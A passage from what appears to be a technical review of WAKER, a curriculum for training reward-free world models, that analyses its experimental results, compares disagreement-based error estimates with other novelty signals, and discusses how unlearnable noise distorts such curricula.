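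Error and disagreement both fell sharply in PointMaze and Drawer. In Hopper, error fell by a fifth while disagreement stayed the same. In Hammer and U-Maze, disagreement fell but error did not, so a drop in disagreement is weak evidence that a model has improved.

Chen and colleagues also tested an explorer whose bonus for disagreement ignored whether the main policy could recover. They measured how much each step of real interaction reduced disagreement on a fixed set of the main policy's transitions. RECON reduced it most. The explorer with the unscaled bonus did worse than V-MAIL, which only imitates the expert. Its later task performance also suffered, most clearly in Walker and PointMaze.

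This is weaker evidence against WAKER than it may seem. The unscaled explorer was also rewarded for imitation, so it did not seek uncertainty alone, and efficiency was measured by the fall in disagreement rather than in error. More importantly, the test covered only transitions relevant to a known task. A reward-free explorer has to prepare for every task, so data on other transitions is still useful, and it has no demonstrations from which to learn which uncertain states matter.

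### Disagreement compared with other novelty signals

Disagreement might still be a better guide to useful data than the alternatives. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared it with two other signals in the driving simulator CARLA. All three agents used DreamerV3, the successor to WAKER's DreamerV2, and explored one town for 500,000 steps without a task reward. The first sought disagreement among eight predictors. The second used the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards transitions that a single model predicts badly. The third used random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and a poor copy indicates an unfamiliar state.

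Khanzada and Kwon first ran the exploration policies, without further training, on four routes in a second town. They then froze the world models, used a reward to train task policies for 10,000 steps in the first town, and tested these policies in the second town too. The results are average success rates in the second town, in percent.

| Signal during exploration | Exploration policy alone | Lane following | Collision avoidance |
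|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 73.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| RND | 55.8 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| ICM | 48.6 | 79.6 | 85.0 |

Disagreement did best in two of the three tests and came close to RND in lane following. But an episode ended at the first collision or lane crossing, and the disagreement reward is a variance, which is never negative, so that agent could only gain by staying on the road longer. Khanzada and Kwon normalized the other two rewards to average about zero, which gave those agents much less reason to keep driving. This confounder could explain much of the difference between the exploration policies. It could also affect the other two columns, because each task policy started as a copy of the exploration policy.

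The experiment also measured driving performance rather than prediction accuracy. It supports using disagreement to collect useful experience, but it can't show whether the model predicted worst where disagreement was highest.

### Comparing environments on one scale

A curriculum also needs a measure of disagreement that is comparable across environments. If latent values vary three times as widely in one environment as in another, the same relative error makes disagreement measured as variance nine times larger. Total variation distance avoids this problem because stretching the latent space does not change the overlap between two distributions.

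Raw values can be misleading when compared across environments. In Chen and colleagues' results with CMIL, the prediction error in U-Maze was about 130 times the error in PointMaze, yet U-Maze had the lower disagreement. Each task had its own world model, so the scales would not necessarily match. WAKER reduces this problem by using a single model for all environments, but very different environments can still occupy parts of the latent space with different scales.

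This is why Rigter and colleagues standardized the walking robot and Clean Up separately in their two-domain model. Suppose four terrains have disagreements of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and four block arrangements have 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.040. The last arrangement stands out, with almost three times the disagreement of the next one in its domain. But if WAKER-M standardized all eight values together, at its usual temperature of 1, it would give that arrangement a probability of only 4%. The four terrains would get 88% between them, and even the best-predicted terrain would get 12%. With separate standardization, the last arrangement gets 41%, the worst terrain 28% and the best-predicted terrain 2%. (These figures leave out the 20% of uniform sampling.)

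Standardizing each domain separately is an improvement if the tenfold gap between the domains is only a difference of scale, but not if the model really predicts the walking robot worse. Disagreement alone can't show which is true. The regret bound doesn't justify normalizing, since it multiplies the error by the same constant in every environment.

The same distortion can occur within a domain, where WAKER does not correct for it. Steep ground jolts a robot more than flat ground, so its latent state may change more at each step. Disagreement would then be higher on steep ground even if the model were equally accurate on both in relative terms, and this could explain part of WAKER's preference for steep terrain.

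### From model error to regret

Even a perfect measure of model error could rank environments wrongly by regret. The umbrella carrier can have a model error of 1 and no regret, while the agent choosing between two doors has an error of 0.005 and nearly the largest possible regret.

Unlike regret, model error also has no safeguard against impossible levels. On a slope that no robot could climb, the model may still predict the robot's falls badly, and WAKER will keep returning to that slope as long as the networks' predictions of the falls differ. For reward-free training, this isn't entirely wasteful, because a different task might be possible on the same slope.

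Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tested whether prediction error improves an estimate of regret when the reward is known. They start from positive value loss (PVL), the score that robust PLR and ACCEL use. They argue that PVL reflects only errors in the value function, whereas regret also depends on where actions lead. Their estimate for an episode τ of *T* steps adds the average transition-prediction loss, ATPL:

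$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}(\tau) = \text{PVL}(\tau) + \alpha\,\text{ATPL}(\tau), \qquad \text{ATPL}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} L_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t)$$

*L*<sub>trans</sub> is the difference between the next observation a recurrent network predicts and the one the agent receives. Because TRACED uses this observed error rather than ensemble disagreement, it tests model error without the added uncertainty of an estimate.

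TRACED also scores each level's co-learnability, which is how much the estimated regret on other levels falls after the agent trains on that level. It ranks levels by estimated regret plus β times co-learnability, and is otherwise the same as ACCEL.

After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents solved 66% of 12 unfamiliar mazes on average, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and robust PLR 65%. For a two-legged walker on six types of terrain, TRACED's average return after 10,000 updates was 90 out of 300, compared with 50 for ACCEL.

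It is unclear how much of this gain comes from prediction error. Cho and colleagues removed each component in two sets of maze experiments, and the results conflict. The table gives average solve rates in percent, with standard errors.

| Version | Ablation by component | Ablation by weight |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, with neither addition | 49 ± 4 | |
| Co-learnability only (α = 0) | 40 ± 4 | 60 ± 10 |
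| Prediction error only (β = 0) | 65 ± 3 | 50 ± 9 |
| Both (α = β = 1) | 70 ± 4 | 70 ± 4 |
| Both, with α = 100 | | 7 ± 1 |

Under Cho and colleagues' definitions, both columns should describe the same algorithms. In the first column, prediction error accounts for nearly all the improvement, and co-learnability alone does worse than ACCEL. In the second column, removing prediction error lowers the result by only 10 points, while removing co-learnability lowers it by 20. For the walker, prediction error alone raised the average return from 50 to 78 and co-learnability alone raised it to 62, but the standard errors were between 11 and 18. Together, the ablations support including prediction error but don't establish how much it contributes.

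Prediction error may also help because it measures a level's complexity, apart from any link to regret. Adding it to ACCEL made levels more complex much sooner, in both the mazes and the walker's terrain. After 10,000 updates, 15% of the terrains in TRACED's buffer were in the most difficult category, while ACCEL's buffer had none. How quickly levels get harder strongly affects these methods. Rutherford and colleagues compared the older scores with success rates, but Cho and colleagues did not compare their estimate with true regret. They did run TRACED in a multi-robot version of the same navigation simulator, where it did better than robust PLR and about as well as SFL, which uses success rates directly.

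Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that prediction error tightens the regret estimate, but they treat an upper bound as an exact value. Under smoothness assumptions, they show that errors in the dynamics contribute at most *c* × ATPL to the gap between regret and PVL, where *c* is a constant. They conclude that setting α = *c* cancels this contribution. But if *c* is 1 and a level has an ATPL of 0.2, the true contribution could be anything up to 0.2. If the network mispredicts only background details that never affect the return, the contribution is zero, and adding 0.2 makes the estimate worse.

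Of the settings tested in these experiments, α = 100 comes closest to a curriculum based on model error alone, because prediction error overwhelms the other terms. Agents trained with it solved 7% of the mazes, compared with 23% for domain randomization after the same number of updates. Prediction error was a very poor replacement for a reward-based score, though it was useful as a supplement.

This doesn't mean WAKER's approach should fail, because the two methods use the selected environments differently. TRACED trains its policy directly on the levels it selects, and an agent that can't yet solve a level learns little from it, even if the network's prediction error is high. WAKER uses the selected environments to train its world model, which can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

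## Measured gains in robustness and generalization

Rigter and colleagues tested WAKER in four simulated domains where the agent sees only 64-by-64-pixel images. Terrain Walker and Terrain Hopper put a two-legged robot and a one-legged robot, respectively, on the same kinds of terrain. In Clean Up, a robot pushes blocks, and in Car Clean Up, a car pushes them.

The four domains have 14 tasks in total. The walker has five tasks, and the hopper has three, which are hopping forward, hopping backward and standing. Each of the two block domains has three tasks, called sort, sort-reverse and push. In push, the agent must move every block to the blue goal, whatever the block's color.

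For each method in each domain, Rigter and colleagues trained five world models from different random seeds. Each run took six days on one NVIDIA V100 GPU, enough for 7.4 million steps in the terrain domains and 8.2 million in the block domains. They report a total of 120 world models and about 720 GPU-days. However, their main results cover nine combinations of curriculum and exploration policy, which would require 180 models and 1,080 GPU-days, so the reported total may omit some runs.

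They compared the two versions of WAKER with four other ways of choosing environments:

- **Domain randomization** draws from the default distribution throughout.
- **Gradual expansion** draws a new environment from that distribution 20% of the time. Otherwise it draws from the same distribution restricted to environments it has already visited.
- **The re-weighting oracle** uses the default distribution 20% of the time and otherwise samples only the most complex environments. These are the steepest corner of the terrain range, or the largest arena with four blocks.
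- **The hardest-environment oracle** always uses the single most complex setting. For terrain, this is an amplitude of 1 and a length scale of 0.2. For blocks, it is the largest arena with two blocks of each color.

Both oracles need someone who already knows which environments are complex.

### Performance on the worst tenth of environments

The table shows each method's CVaR 0.1 (the average of its worst 10% of scores) with Plan2Explore as the exploration policy. Terrain scores are total rewards, with a maximum of about 1,000. Block scores are the fraction of blocks in the correct goal area when the episode ends.

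| Task | WAKER-M | WAKER-R | Domain randomization | Gradual expansion | Re-weighting oracle | Hardest-environment oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: sort | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.397 | 0.426 | 0.482 | 0.240 |
| Clean Up: sort-reverse | 0.741 | 0.586 | 0.395 | 0.490 | 0.537 | 0.230 |
| Clean Up: push | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.262 |
| Car Clean Up: sort | 0.894 | 0.815 | 0.665 | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.041 |
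| Car Clean Up: sort-reverse | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 0.567 | 0.043 |
| Car Clean Up: push | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.046 |
| Walker: walk | 818 | 805 | 749 | 741 | 792 | 543 |
| Walker: run | 313 | 303 | 280 | 300 | 306 | 223 |
| Walker: flip | 955 | 938 | 936 | 946 | 952 | 963 |
| Walker: stand | 941 | 945 | 937 | 939 | 923 | 829 |
| Walker: walk backward | 753 | 722 | 730 | 700 | 712 | 419 |
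| Hopper: hop | 342 | 301 | 279 | 268 | 346 | 223 |
| Hopper: hop backward | 331 | 284 | 299 | 286 | 324 | 204 |
| Hopper: stand | 640 | 699 | 662 | 625 | 657 | 507 |

WAKER-M beat domain randomization on every task except standing with the hopper. The gains were largest in the block domains, where the worst-tenth score for sorting rose from 0.397 to 0.711. Gains on terrain were smaller, at 9% for walking and 23% for hopping, and the walker's standing score hardly changed because domain randomization already scored close to the maximum.

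Five training runs per method leave considerable uncertainty about individual tasks. Judging by the published standard deviations, the difference between WAKER-M and domain randomization is more than twice its standard error on nine of the 14 tasks. Rigter and colleagues instead pooled the tasks and estimated the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. They called an improvement significant if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above one half. Both versions of WAKER improved significantly on domain randomization by this test when they used Plan2Explore.

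The test measures how often a method wins but not the size of its advantage. The 14 tasks are also not independent, because all the tasks in a domain use the same five world models. One unusually good model can raise three or five scores at once, so an interval that treats the scores as independent will be too narrow. The direction of the result is still convincing because it appears in four domains, each with its own models.

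### Why the averages differ less

On the sorting task in Clean Up, WAKER-M averaged 0.973 over all 100 environments and domain randomization averaged 0.929, a difference of 0.044. On the worst tenth of environments, the difference was 0.314. That tenth contributes a tenth of 0.314, or about 0.031, to the overall difference of 0.044. On the other nine tenths, both methods sorted almost every block.

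Clean Up's arena generation also keeps the averages high. The default distribution draws one of five arena sizes, numbered 0 to 4, and then a number of blocks between zero and the size number. About 46% of arenas contain no blocks, and Rigter and colleagues count an empty arena as fully completed. Only 13% contain three or four blocks, so an agent could fail badly in crowded arenas and still average above 0.9.

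On the terrain tasks, WAKER-M's average score was lower than domain randomization's on five of the eight tasks, by 1% to 2% on four and by 8% on standing with the hopper. For hopping, the worst-tenth score rose from 279 to 342 while the overall average fell from 492 to 484, which implies that the average over the other 90% of terrains fell from about 515 to 500. This is the expected effect of a curriculum that moves a fixed budget of data toward steep ground.

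Rigter and colleagues conclude that WAKER improves robustness without reducing average performance. Pooled over all tasks, WAKER-M's average was significantly better than domain randomization's, but this result came from the block domains. On terrain, it would be more accurate to say that WAKER reduces average performance slightly.

### How much the error estimates contribute in Clean Up

WAKER's advantage in the block domains may come partly from how its buffer works, regardless of any information in its error estimates. Rigter and colleagues describe an error buffer with one entry for each of Clean Up's 35 parameter combinations, however often the default distribution produces each one. Only five combinations are empty arenas, and 13 have three or four blocks.

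Suppose the error estimates were pure noise. WAKER would then, on average, pick each combination equally often in the 80% of episodes where it uses the buffer. Including the 20% of ordinary domain randomization, the training data would look like this:

| Arenas | Share under domain randomization | Share under WAKER with uninformative errors |
|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 46% | 21% |
| Three or four blocks | 13% | 32% |

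Sampling the 35 combinations equally would produce crowded arenas about two and a half times as often as domain randomization does, without any knowledge of where the model is wrong. None of the baselines controls for this. Gradual expansion keeps the default weights, so it becomes the same as domain randomization once it has visited all 35 combinations. Without a baseline that samples the combinations equally, the Clean Up results can't show how much of the gain comes from estimating error.

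The terrain domains don't have this problem. Their parameters are continuous, so uniform draws fill the buffer evenly, and replaying its entries at random would roughly reproduce the default distribution. Gradual expansion is a fair control because it revisits old terrains in 80% of episodes, as WAKER does, but doesn't use estimated error to choose them. It did no better than domain randomization at walking or hopping. WAKER-M's smaller gains on terrain are therefore better evidence than its larger gains in Clean Up that choosing environments by estimated error helps.

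### Curricula designed by hand

On terrain, the re-weighting oracle did about as well as WAKER-M. It was slightly ahead on two of the hopper's three tasks and slightly behind on the other six terrain tasks, mostly by less than the spread between runs. A trainer who already knows that steep terrain is hard can get most of WAKER's benefit by sampling steep terrain more often.

The same approach did not work with blocks. The re-weighting oracle scored 0.482 on sorting in Clean Up, well below WAKER-M's 0.711, and in Car Clean Up it scored below domain randomization on all three tasks. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it collected too little variety because it concentrated on arenas with four blocks. A trainer who knows which environments are hardest still has to decide how much data to collect from the rest, and WAKER adjusts that balance during training.

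Training only on the hardest environment did much worse. In Car Clean Up, its worst-tenth scores were below 0.05, compared with at least 0.659 for domain randomization. The hardest-environment models had never seen a small arena or one with a different mix of blocks. This fits the regret bound, which depends on the largest error over all environments, not just the error in the most complex one. In flipping with the walker, however, the hardest-environment oracle scored best, at 963, though all six methods scored above 935.

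### Environments outside the training range

Rigter and colleagues also tested the policies in out-of-distribution (OOD) environments, outside the range available in training. For blocks, they used the largest arena with five blocks, one more than the training maximum. For terrain, they used a length scale of 0.15, which is 25% shorter than the training minimum and gives sharper peaks. They also used a separate set of terrains with stairs. The scores below are averages over each domain's tasks, not over the worst tenth.

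| Test | WAKER-M | WAKER-R | Domain randomization | Re-weighting oracle | Hardest-environment oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, extra block | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.329 | 0.515 | 0.475 |
| Car Clean Up, extra block | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.695 | 0.676 |
| Walker, steep | 660 | 648 | 603 | 674 | 665 |
| Walker, stairs | 666 | 673 | 623 | 684 | 642 |
| Hopper, steep | 322 | 299 | 260 | 300 | 297 |
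| Hopper, stairs | 398 | 417 | 404 | 396 | 334 |

WAKER-M beat domain randomization on five of the six tests. The averages understate its effect on the walker's movement because flipping and standing scores are near the maximum under every method. On steep ground, WAKER-M raised the walking score from 513 to 631 and the backward-walking score from 466 to 554.

WAKER's curriculum moves toward steep terrain and crowded arenas, and four of these tests use terrain slightly steeper, or an arena slightly more crowded, than any in the training range. More practice near that end of the range should help on these tests even if the model is poor elsewhere. The effect is strong enough that a model can score well on the extra-block test despite very poor robustness over the training range, as the hardest-environment oracle did in Car Clean Up. On the worst tenth of ordinary arenas for sorting, it scored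 0.041, compared with 0.665 for domain randomization. With an extra block, it averaged 0.676 over the three tasks, compared with 0.598 for domain randomization.

Stairs are a different kind of terrain, so they are a better test of generalization, and the results there are mixed. The walker improved by 7%, with most of the gain from walking forward and backward. The hopper's average score did not improve. Its hopping score rose from 251 to 292, but its standing score fell from 772 to 721, and the larger standing scores dominate the average. Rigter and colleagues didn't test changes unrelated to complexity, such as slippery ground, a heavier robot or different lighting, so it is unknown whether WAKER helps with those.

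### Prediction errors and the amount of data

If WAKER works as intended, its world models should also make smaller errors in the environments they predict worst. Rigter and colleagues tested this by comparing each predicted image with the real one pixel by pixel. WAKER's advantage over domain randomization was large in the block domains and small on terrain, as in the task scores. The advantage also appeared when a random policy collected the test trajectories, so it does not depend entirely on the behavior of trained task policies.

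This makes it more likely that the better scores came from better models rather than from extra practice on hard terrain during policy training. But the measure covers only one step at a time, while policies train on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. It also weights every pixel equally, so it gives little weight to a misplaced block, which changes only a few pixels in a small image but could decide whether a sorting task succeeds.

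Rigter and colleagues also trained policies in snapshots of each world model taken during data collection. WAKER was ahead of domain randomization at most stages on both the worst-tenth and OOD tests, and its lead tended to grow with more data. The researchers suggest that WAKER might be especially useful at larger scales. The lead can't keep growing indefinitely in a fixed family of environments, because domain randomization also collects data on rare terrain and would eventually have enough. The lead might last longer in larger families, where the difficult cases are rarer.

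### One model for two domains

The single world model for Clean Up and Terrain Walker trained on eight million steps in total. WAKER-M chose the domain as well as the environment, while domain randomization picked each domain half the time. Rigter and colleagues added unused actions to Clean Up to give the two robots the same action format.

In the reported results, WAKER-M did better in both domains, but the walker's gains were modest. On the worst tenth of terrains, WAKER-M scored 539 for walking and 195 for running, compared with 499 and 193 for domain randomization. With standard deviations of about 43 points for walking, neither difference is conclusive. On stairs, the two methods scored about the same.

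When WAKER-M shared one model across both domains, its walking score fell from 818 to 539 and its sorting score in Clean Up fell from 0.711 to 0.348. Much of the drop may be due to having less data per domain, since the combined run was about as long as a run on one domain alone. The experiment shows that the method can run across two unlike domains, but gives little evidence about whether its advantage would hold across dozens.

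### The exploration policy matters more

Replacing Plan2Explore with random actions lowered nearly all the scores, whichever method chose the environments. WAKER-M still had a significant advantage over domain randomization overall. On the sorting task in Car Clean Up, WAKER-M scored 0.433 in the worst tenth of environments, compared with 0.337 for domain randomization. But both methods scored almost zero on sorting in Clean Up, and neither learned to do anything useful with the hopper.

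For the walker, the two choices can be compared directly. These are the worst-tenth scores for walking:

| | Random actions | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 224 | 749 |
| WAKER-M | 244 | 818 |

Better exploration within each terrain added more than 500 points, while better terrain selection added 20 with random actions and 69 with Plan2Explore. When effort is limited, improving the exploration policy should come before adding a curriculum.

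### WAKER-M against WAKER-R

WAKER-M had the higher worst-tenth score on 12 of the 14 tasks with Plan2Explore. Some gaps were small, such as 0.906 versus 0.888 for pushing in Car Clean Up, and others substantial, such as 0.741 versus 0.586 for sort-reverse in Clean Up. WAKER-R scored higher on standing with both robots. It also had the higher average on stairs with both, although those differences were within the usual spread between runs.

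Rigter and colleagues expected WAKER-M to perform best because it targets the largest error, in line with the regret bound. WAKER-R instead favors environments where the error is falling. This should help most when the high error in some environments is only noise, but Rigter and colleagues did not design any of the four domains to include such an environment.

### Regret and the lack of replication

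None of these experiments measured regret. Returns are enough to compare two policies' regret on the same terrain, because the unknown best return cancels out and a policy that earns 50 points more has 50 points less regret. But CVaR selects the environments where returns are lowest, and regret may be highest elsewhere. In the hopping task, WAKER-M raised returns on the worst terrains and lowered them slightly on the rest. It probably reduced the hopper's largest regret if that was on steep ground, but may have increased it if it was on gentle ground, where a good policy could earn far more.

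Scores in Clean Up come closer to measuring regret. If every arena can be cleared completely, regret is the shortfall from a score of 1, counted in blocks instead of reward. On that assumption, WAKER-M cut the average regret on the worst tenth of sorting runs from about 0.60 to 0.29.

An average over the worst tenth is also a milder test than the maximum used in the theory. Only about two of 100 uniformly drawn terrains fall in the steepest corner, so the worst-tenth score mostly reflects less extreme terrain. The experiments cover three to five tasks in each domain, whereas the theory covers every possible reward function.

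Rigter and colleagues published the results at the peer-reviewed 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. No independent replication seems to have appeared since, but others have reused the design. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses a scheduler of the same form, which combines ensemble disagreement, a Boltzmann distribution and a share of domain randomization.

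The scheduler averages disagreement over stored experience, whereas WAKER-M averages it over imagined rollouts, so the scheduler's score covers only situations the agent has encountered. It also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardizing them as WAKER-M does. At a temperature of 1, this makes the environment with the highest disagreement at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the one with the lowest. Good results from such a system would be weak evidence for WAKER, because the system's other components could be responsible.

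The nearest independent check tested only the error signal, and in a different system. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced the Robotic World Model's dynamics model and tested the uncertainty estimates of its follow-up. Over ten episodes, ensemble disagreement was smaller than the actual error at one step and 100 steps ahead. Calibration was better when the networks in the ensemble shared no layers than in the original design, where they share some.

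WAKER-M could tolerate estimates that are too small by the same factor everywhere, because it standardizes them. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* also reports a result that is more troubling for a curriculum. Over whole 400-step trajectories, disagreement did not rank errors detectably better than a much simpler signal, the size of the change the model predicts at each step. A curriculum that favored large predicted changes might therefore choose much the same steep terrain as WAKER, without needing an ensemble. Rigter and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

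## When high error is only noise

WAKER collects more data where the estimated error is high, which helps only if more data can reduce the error. The standard example of an error that data cannot reduce is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will stop exploring once it finds the screen, because every frame is unpredictable and so keeps earning it a reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trace this noisy-TV problem to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. The television may already be on, or the agent may have a remote control that lets it produce new noise at any time.

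In a curriculum, a whole environment can act like the noisy television. Suppose one of the walking robot's terrains has unpredictable gusts of wind. The curriculum chooses the terrain where the robot starts, and it will keep choosing the windy one for as long as the estimated error there stays high. If that terrain took up 70% of a full training run, the model would learn almost nothing new from about 5.2 million of the 7.4 million steps.

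### Where the mistake enters

Randomness alone does not raise the regret bound, because the bound depends on total variation distance, which is zero whenever the predicted odds are right. Suppose gusts push the robot left half the time and right half the time. A policy trained in a model with those odds encounters gusts as often as it would in reality and can learn to brace for them. Even the best possible policy can't predict the next gust, so the gusts alone cause no regret.

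The mistake enters when a program estimates the error by comparing its prediction with what happened next. For an outcome *y* with mean ȳ, the expected squared error of a prediction μ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2\big] = (\mu - \bar{y})^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If a push to the left counts as 0 and a push to the right as 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however much data is added. A model that is wrong by 0.5 about a perfectly predictable outcome has the same squared error, but more data would correct that error.

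The table shows what WAKER's two sampling rules would do with raw prediction errors. Environment A is nearly learned, the model is still learning B, and C is pure noise. WAKER-M uses the errors at the second check, and WAKER-R uses the drop in error between the two checks.

| Environment | Error at first check | Error at second check | Share under WAKER-M's rule | Share under WAKER-R's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
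| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 6% | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 24% | 98% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70% | under 1% |

These shares leave out the 20% of episodes that WAKER draws uniformly. With those included, C would get 63% under the first rule and 7% under the second.

WAKER-M's rule would do worse as training went on. If the model learned A and B perfectly, C's share would rise from 70% to 81%. The rule standardizes the errors, so C's share would still be 81% if its error were 0.0004 instead of 0.40. Even slight noise can therefore dominate once the model has learned everything else. The noisy environment's share can be even higher in a larger family. If one of Clean Up's 35 parameter combinations were noisy and the model predicted the other 34 perfectly, the noisy one's share would be 92%.

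### Disagreement on random outcomes

WAKER avoids much of this problem because it uses ensemble disagreement, which compares the networks' predictions with each other rather than with outcomes. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average outcome. With enough data from the windy terrain, all ten networks should predict the same average push, so their disagreement should approach zero even though individual gusts remain unpredictable. If disagreement in the three environments were 0.04, 0.24 and 0.01, WAKER-M would draw only 8% of its samples from C.

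This takes data, and noisier environments need more of it. If each network learned from its own *n* independent samples, the variance among their predictions would be about Var(*y*)/*n*. For the left-or-right gust, that is 0.025 after 10 samples and 0.00025 after 1,000. WAKER's networks learn from the same data, so they may agree sooner, but the curriculum still has to visit a noisy environment many times before its estimate falls. Some of those visits are worthwhile, because estimating the average of a noisier outcome accurately takes more samples.

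Disagreement may also persist when the networks are too small to fit the whole family of environments. Each network can then only approximate the family, and networks with different starting weights may learn different approximations. A larger network could remove this error, so it isn't strictly noise, but more data won't reduce it for the networks in use.

Partial observability causes a different difficulty, because noise affects the networks' inputs as well as their targets. If static fills part of the camera image, every frame is new, and the encoder may turn it into a latent state unlike any the networks have trained on, so each network extrapolates differently. A long history also contains many events that happened to precede a gust, and each network may treat a different one as the cause.

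Hou and colleagues tested disagreement under noise in MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley whose state is its position and speed. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many the car visited. The noisy version gives the agent an extra control that, when set above zero, freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of bins visited, averaged over five runs, for five of the seven exploration rewards they compared.

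| Exploration reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Prediction error in learned features (ICM) | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

Disagreement lost much less coverage than prediction error, although it still lost a third. Part of that loss may occur even without curiosity, because an agent that set the extra control at random would freeze the car half the time. The comparison includes no such agent, so it doesn't show how much coverage is lost this way. With noise, learning progress led disagreement by 6 points, but its results varied by about 15 points between runs, so the lead is not conclusive. Without noise, disagreement led by 15 points, a much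 clearer difference.

### Scoring progress instead of error

One remedy for error that never falls is to score environments by how fast their error is falling, as WAKER-R does. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) derives a related score from a broader goal, the total fall in error over everything the agent has seen.

Write *e*(*x*, *w<sub>k</sub>*) for the model's error on a transition *x* after *k* updates. If the agent meets *x* at step *t* and training ends at step *T*, the successive falls in error on *x* cancel except for the first and last terms:

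$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big[e(x, w_k) - e(x, w_{k+1})\big] = e(x, w_t) - e(x, w_{T+1})$$

Without discounting, a transition's contribution to the total is therefore its current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. Nobody knows the remaining error in advance. Assuming it is zero gives raw prediction error as the score, and estimating it with the error just after the next update gives one-step progress. Bhaskara and Wang credit both scores to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 papers. In their own method, a second network called the critic learns to predict the error that remains after an update, and the score is the current error minus the critic's prediction.

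The test of the scores used a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern, so the model can learn it. In the right half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The best prediction there is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent started on the random side of the border and took 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent in that half.

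| Score that guides the agent | Final error on learnable cells | Time spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
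| True remaining error, supplied by the researchers | 1.74 | 95% |

With raw prediction error, the agent had almost stopped visiting the learnable half by step 15,000, and its model ended up no better there than an untrained one. The critic network's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level on random cells after only 400 steps. The critic had far less to learn than the world model because it only had to predict the size of the error.

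One-step progress did worse than random movement, which Bhaskara and Wang blame on the noise in measurements from a single observation. The measure is also biased because it checks the improvement on the same observation the model has just trained on. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out to be 1, and the update moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and it would have fallen by the same amount if the pixel had been 0. The average error on the next random pixel is still 0.5. The score therefore records progress at every visit even though the model has learned nothing.

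This poor result does not directly apply to WAKER-R, which averages many readings and measures disagreement along imagined rollouts. The experiment also can't show how WAKER-M would have done, because Bhaskara and Wang compared only scores that need a single world model, which excludes ensemble disagreement.

Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the results. The visit-counting agent spent 59% of its last steps there and had an error of 5.59, while the lookup-table critic spent 32% there and had an error of 1.91. The model trained on each observation once and had no data buffer, so it may have forgotten patterns between visits. If so, the order of visits would matter too. A random walk was also an unusually strong baseline, because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method in a more complex environment.

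Hou and colleagues take a similar approach in larger environments. Their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), trains an error model *g* to predict how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made. With MSE for the current model's mean squared error on the new observation, the reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t$$

In a test with images of handwritten digits, some transitions were fully predictable and others led to a random digit. LPM's reward approached zero for both after about 150 steps. The reward from AMA, which learns to predict the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and temporarily differed between the two kinds of transition.

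In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited an average of 1,434 when one wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Both averages were the highest in their conditions. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states visited 1,276 positions, slightly more than LPM's average of about 1,269. LPM covered more of the maze with noise than without it, which suggests that results varied substantially by chance between runs.

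LPM rewards proportional improvement because it uses the logarithm of the error. In the three-environment example, the errors in A and B both fell by a fifth, so the logarithm fell equally in both. If WAKER-R's rule used the falls in the logarithm, A and B would get 49% each and C would get 2%. Instead, the rule uses absolute falls and gives B 98%, because B's error fell by more. The absolute measure suits the minimax objective better, since B's error is six times A's, but it leaves almost nothing for A.

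Hou and colleagues also prove that information gain, the amount the model learns from new data, is at most a constant times LPM's reward, and that under certain conditions one is zero exactly when the other is. They present this as proof that the reward tracks information gain, but a higher reward need not mean a larger gain. The proof also assumes that noise is the same size everywhere, whereas the problem for a curriculum is that some environments are noisier than others.

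### When progress is the wrong score

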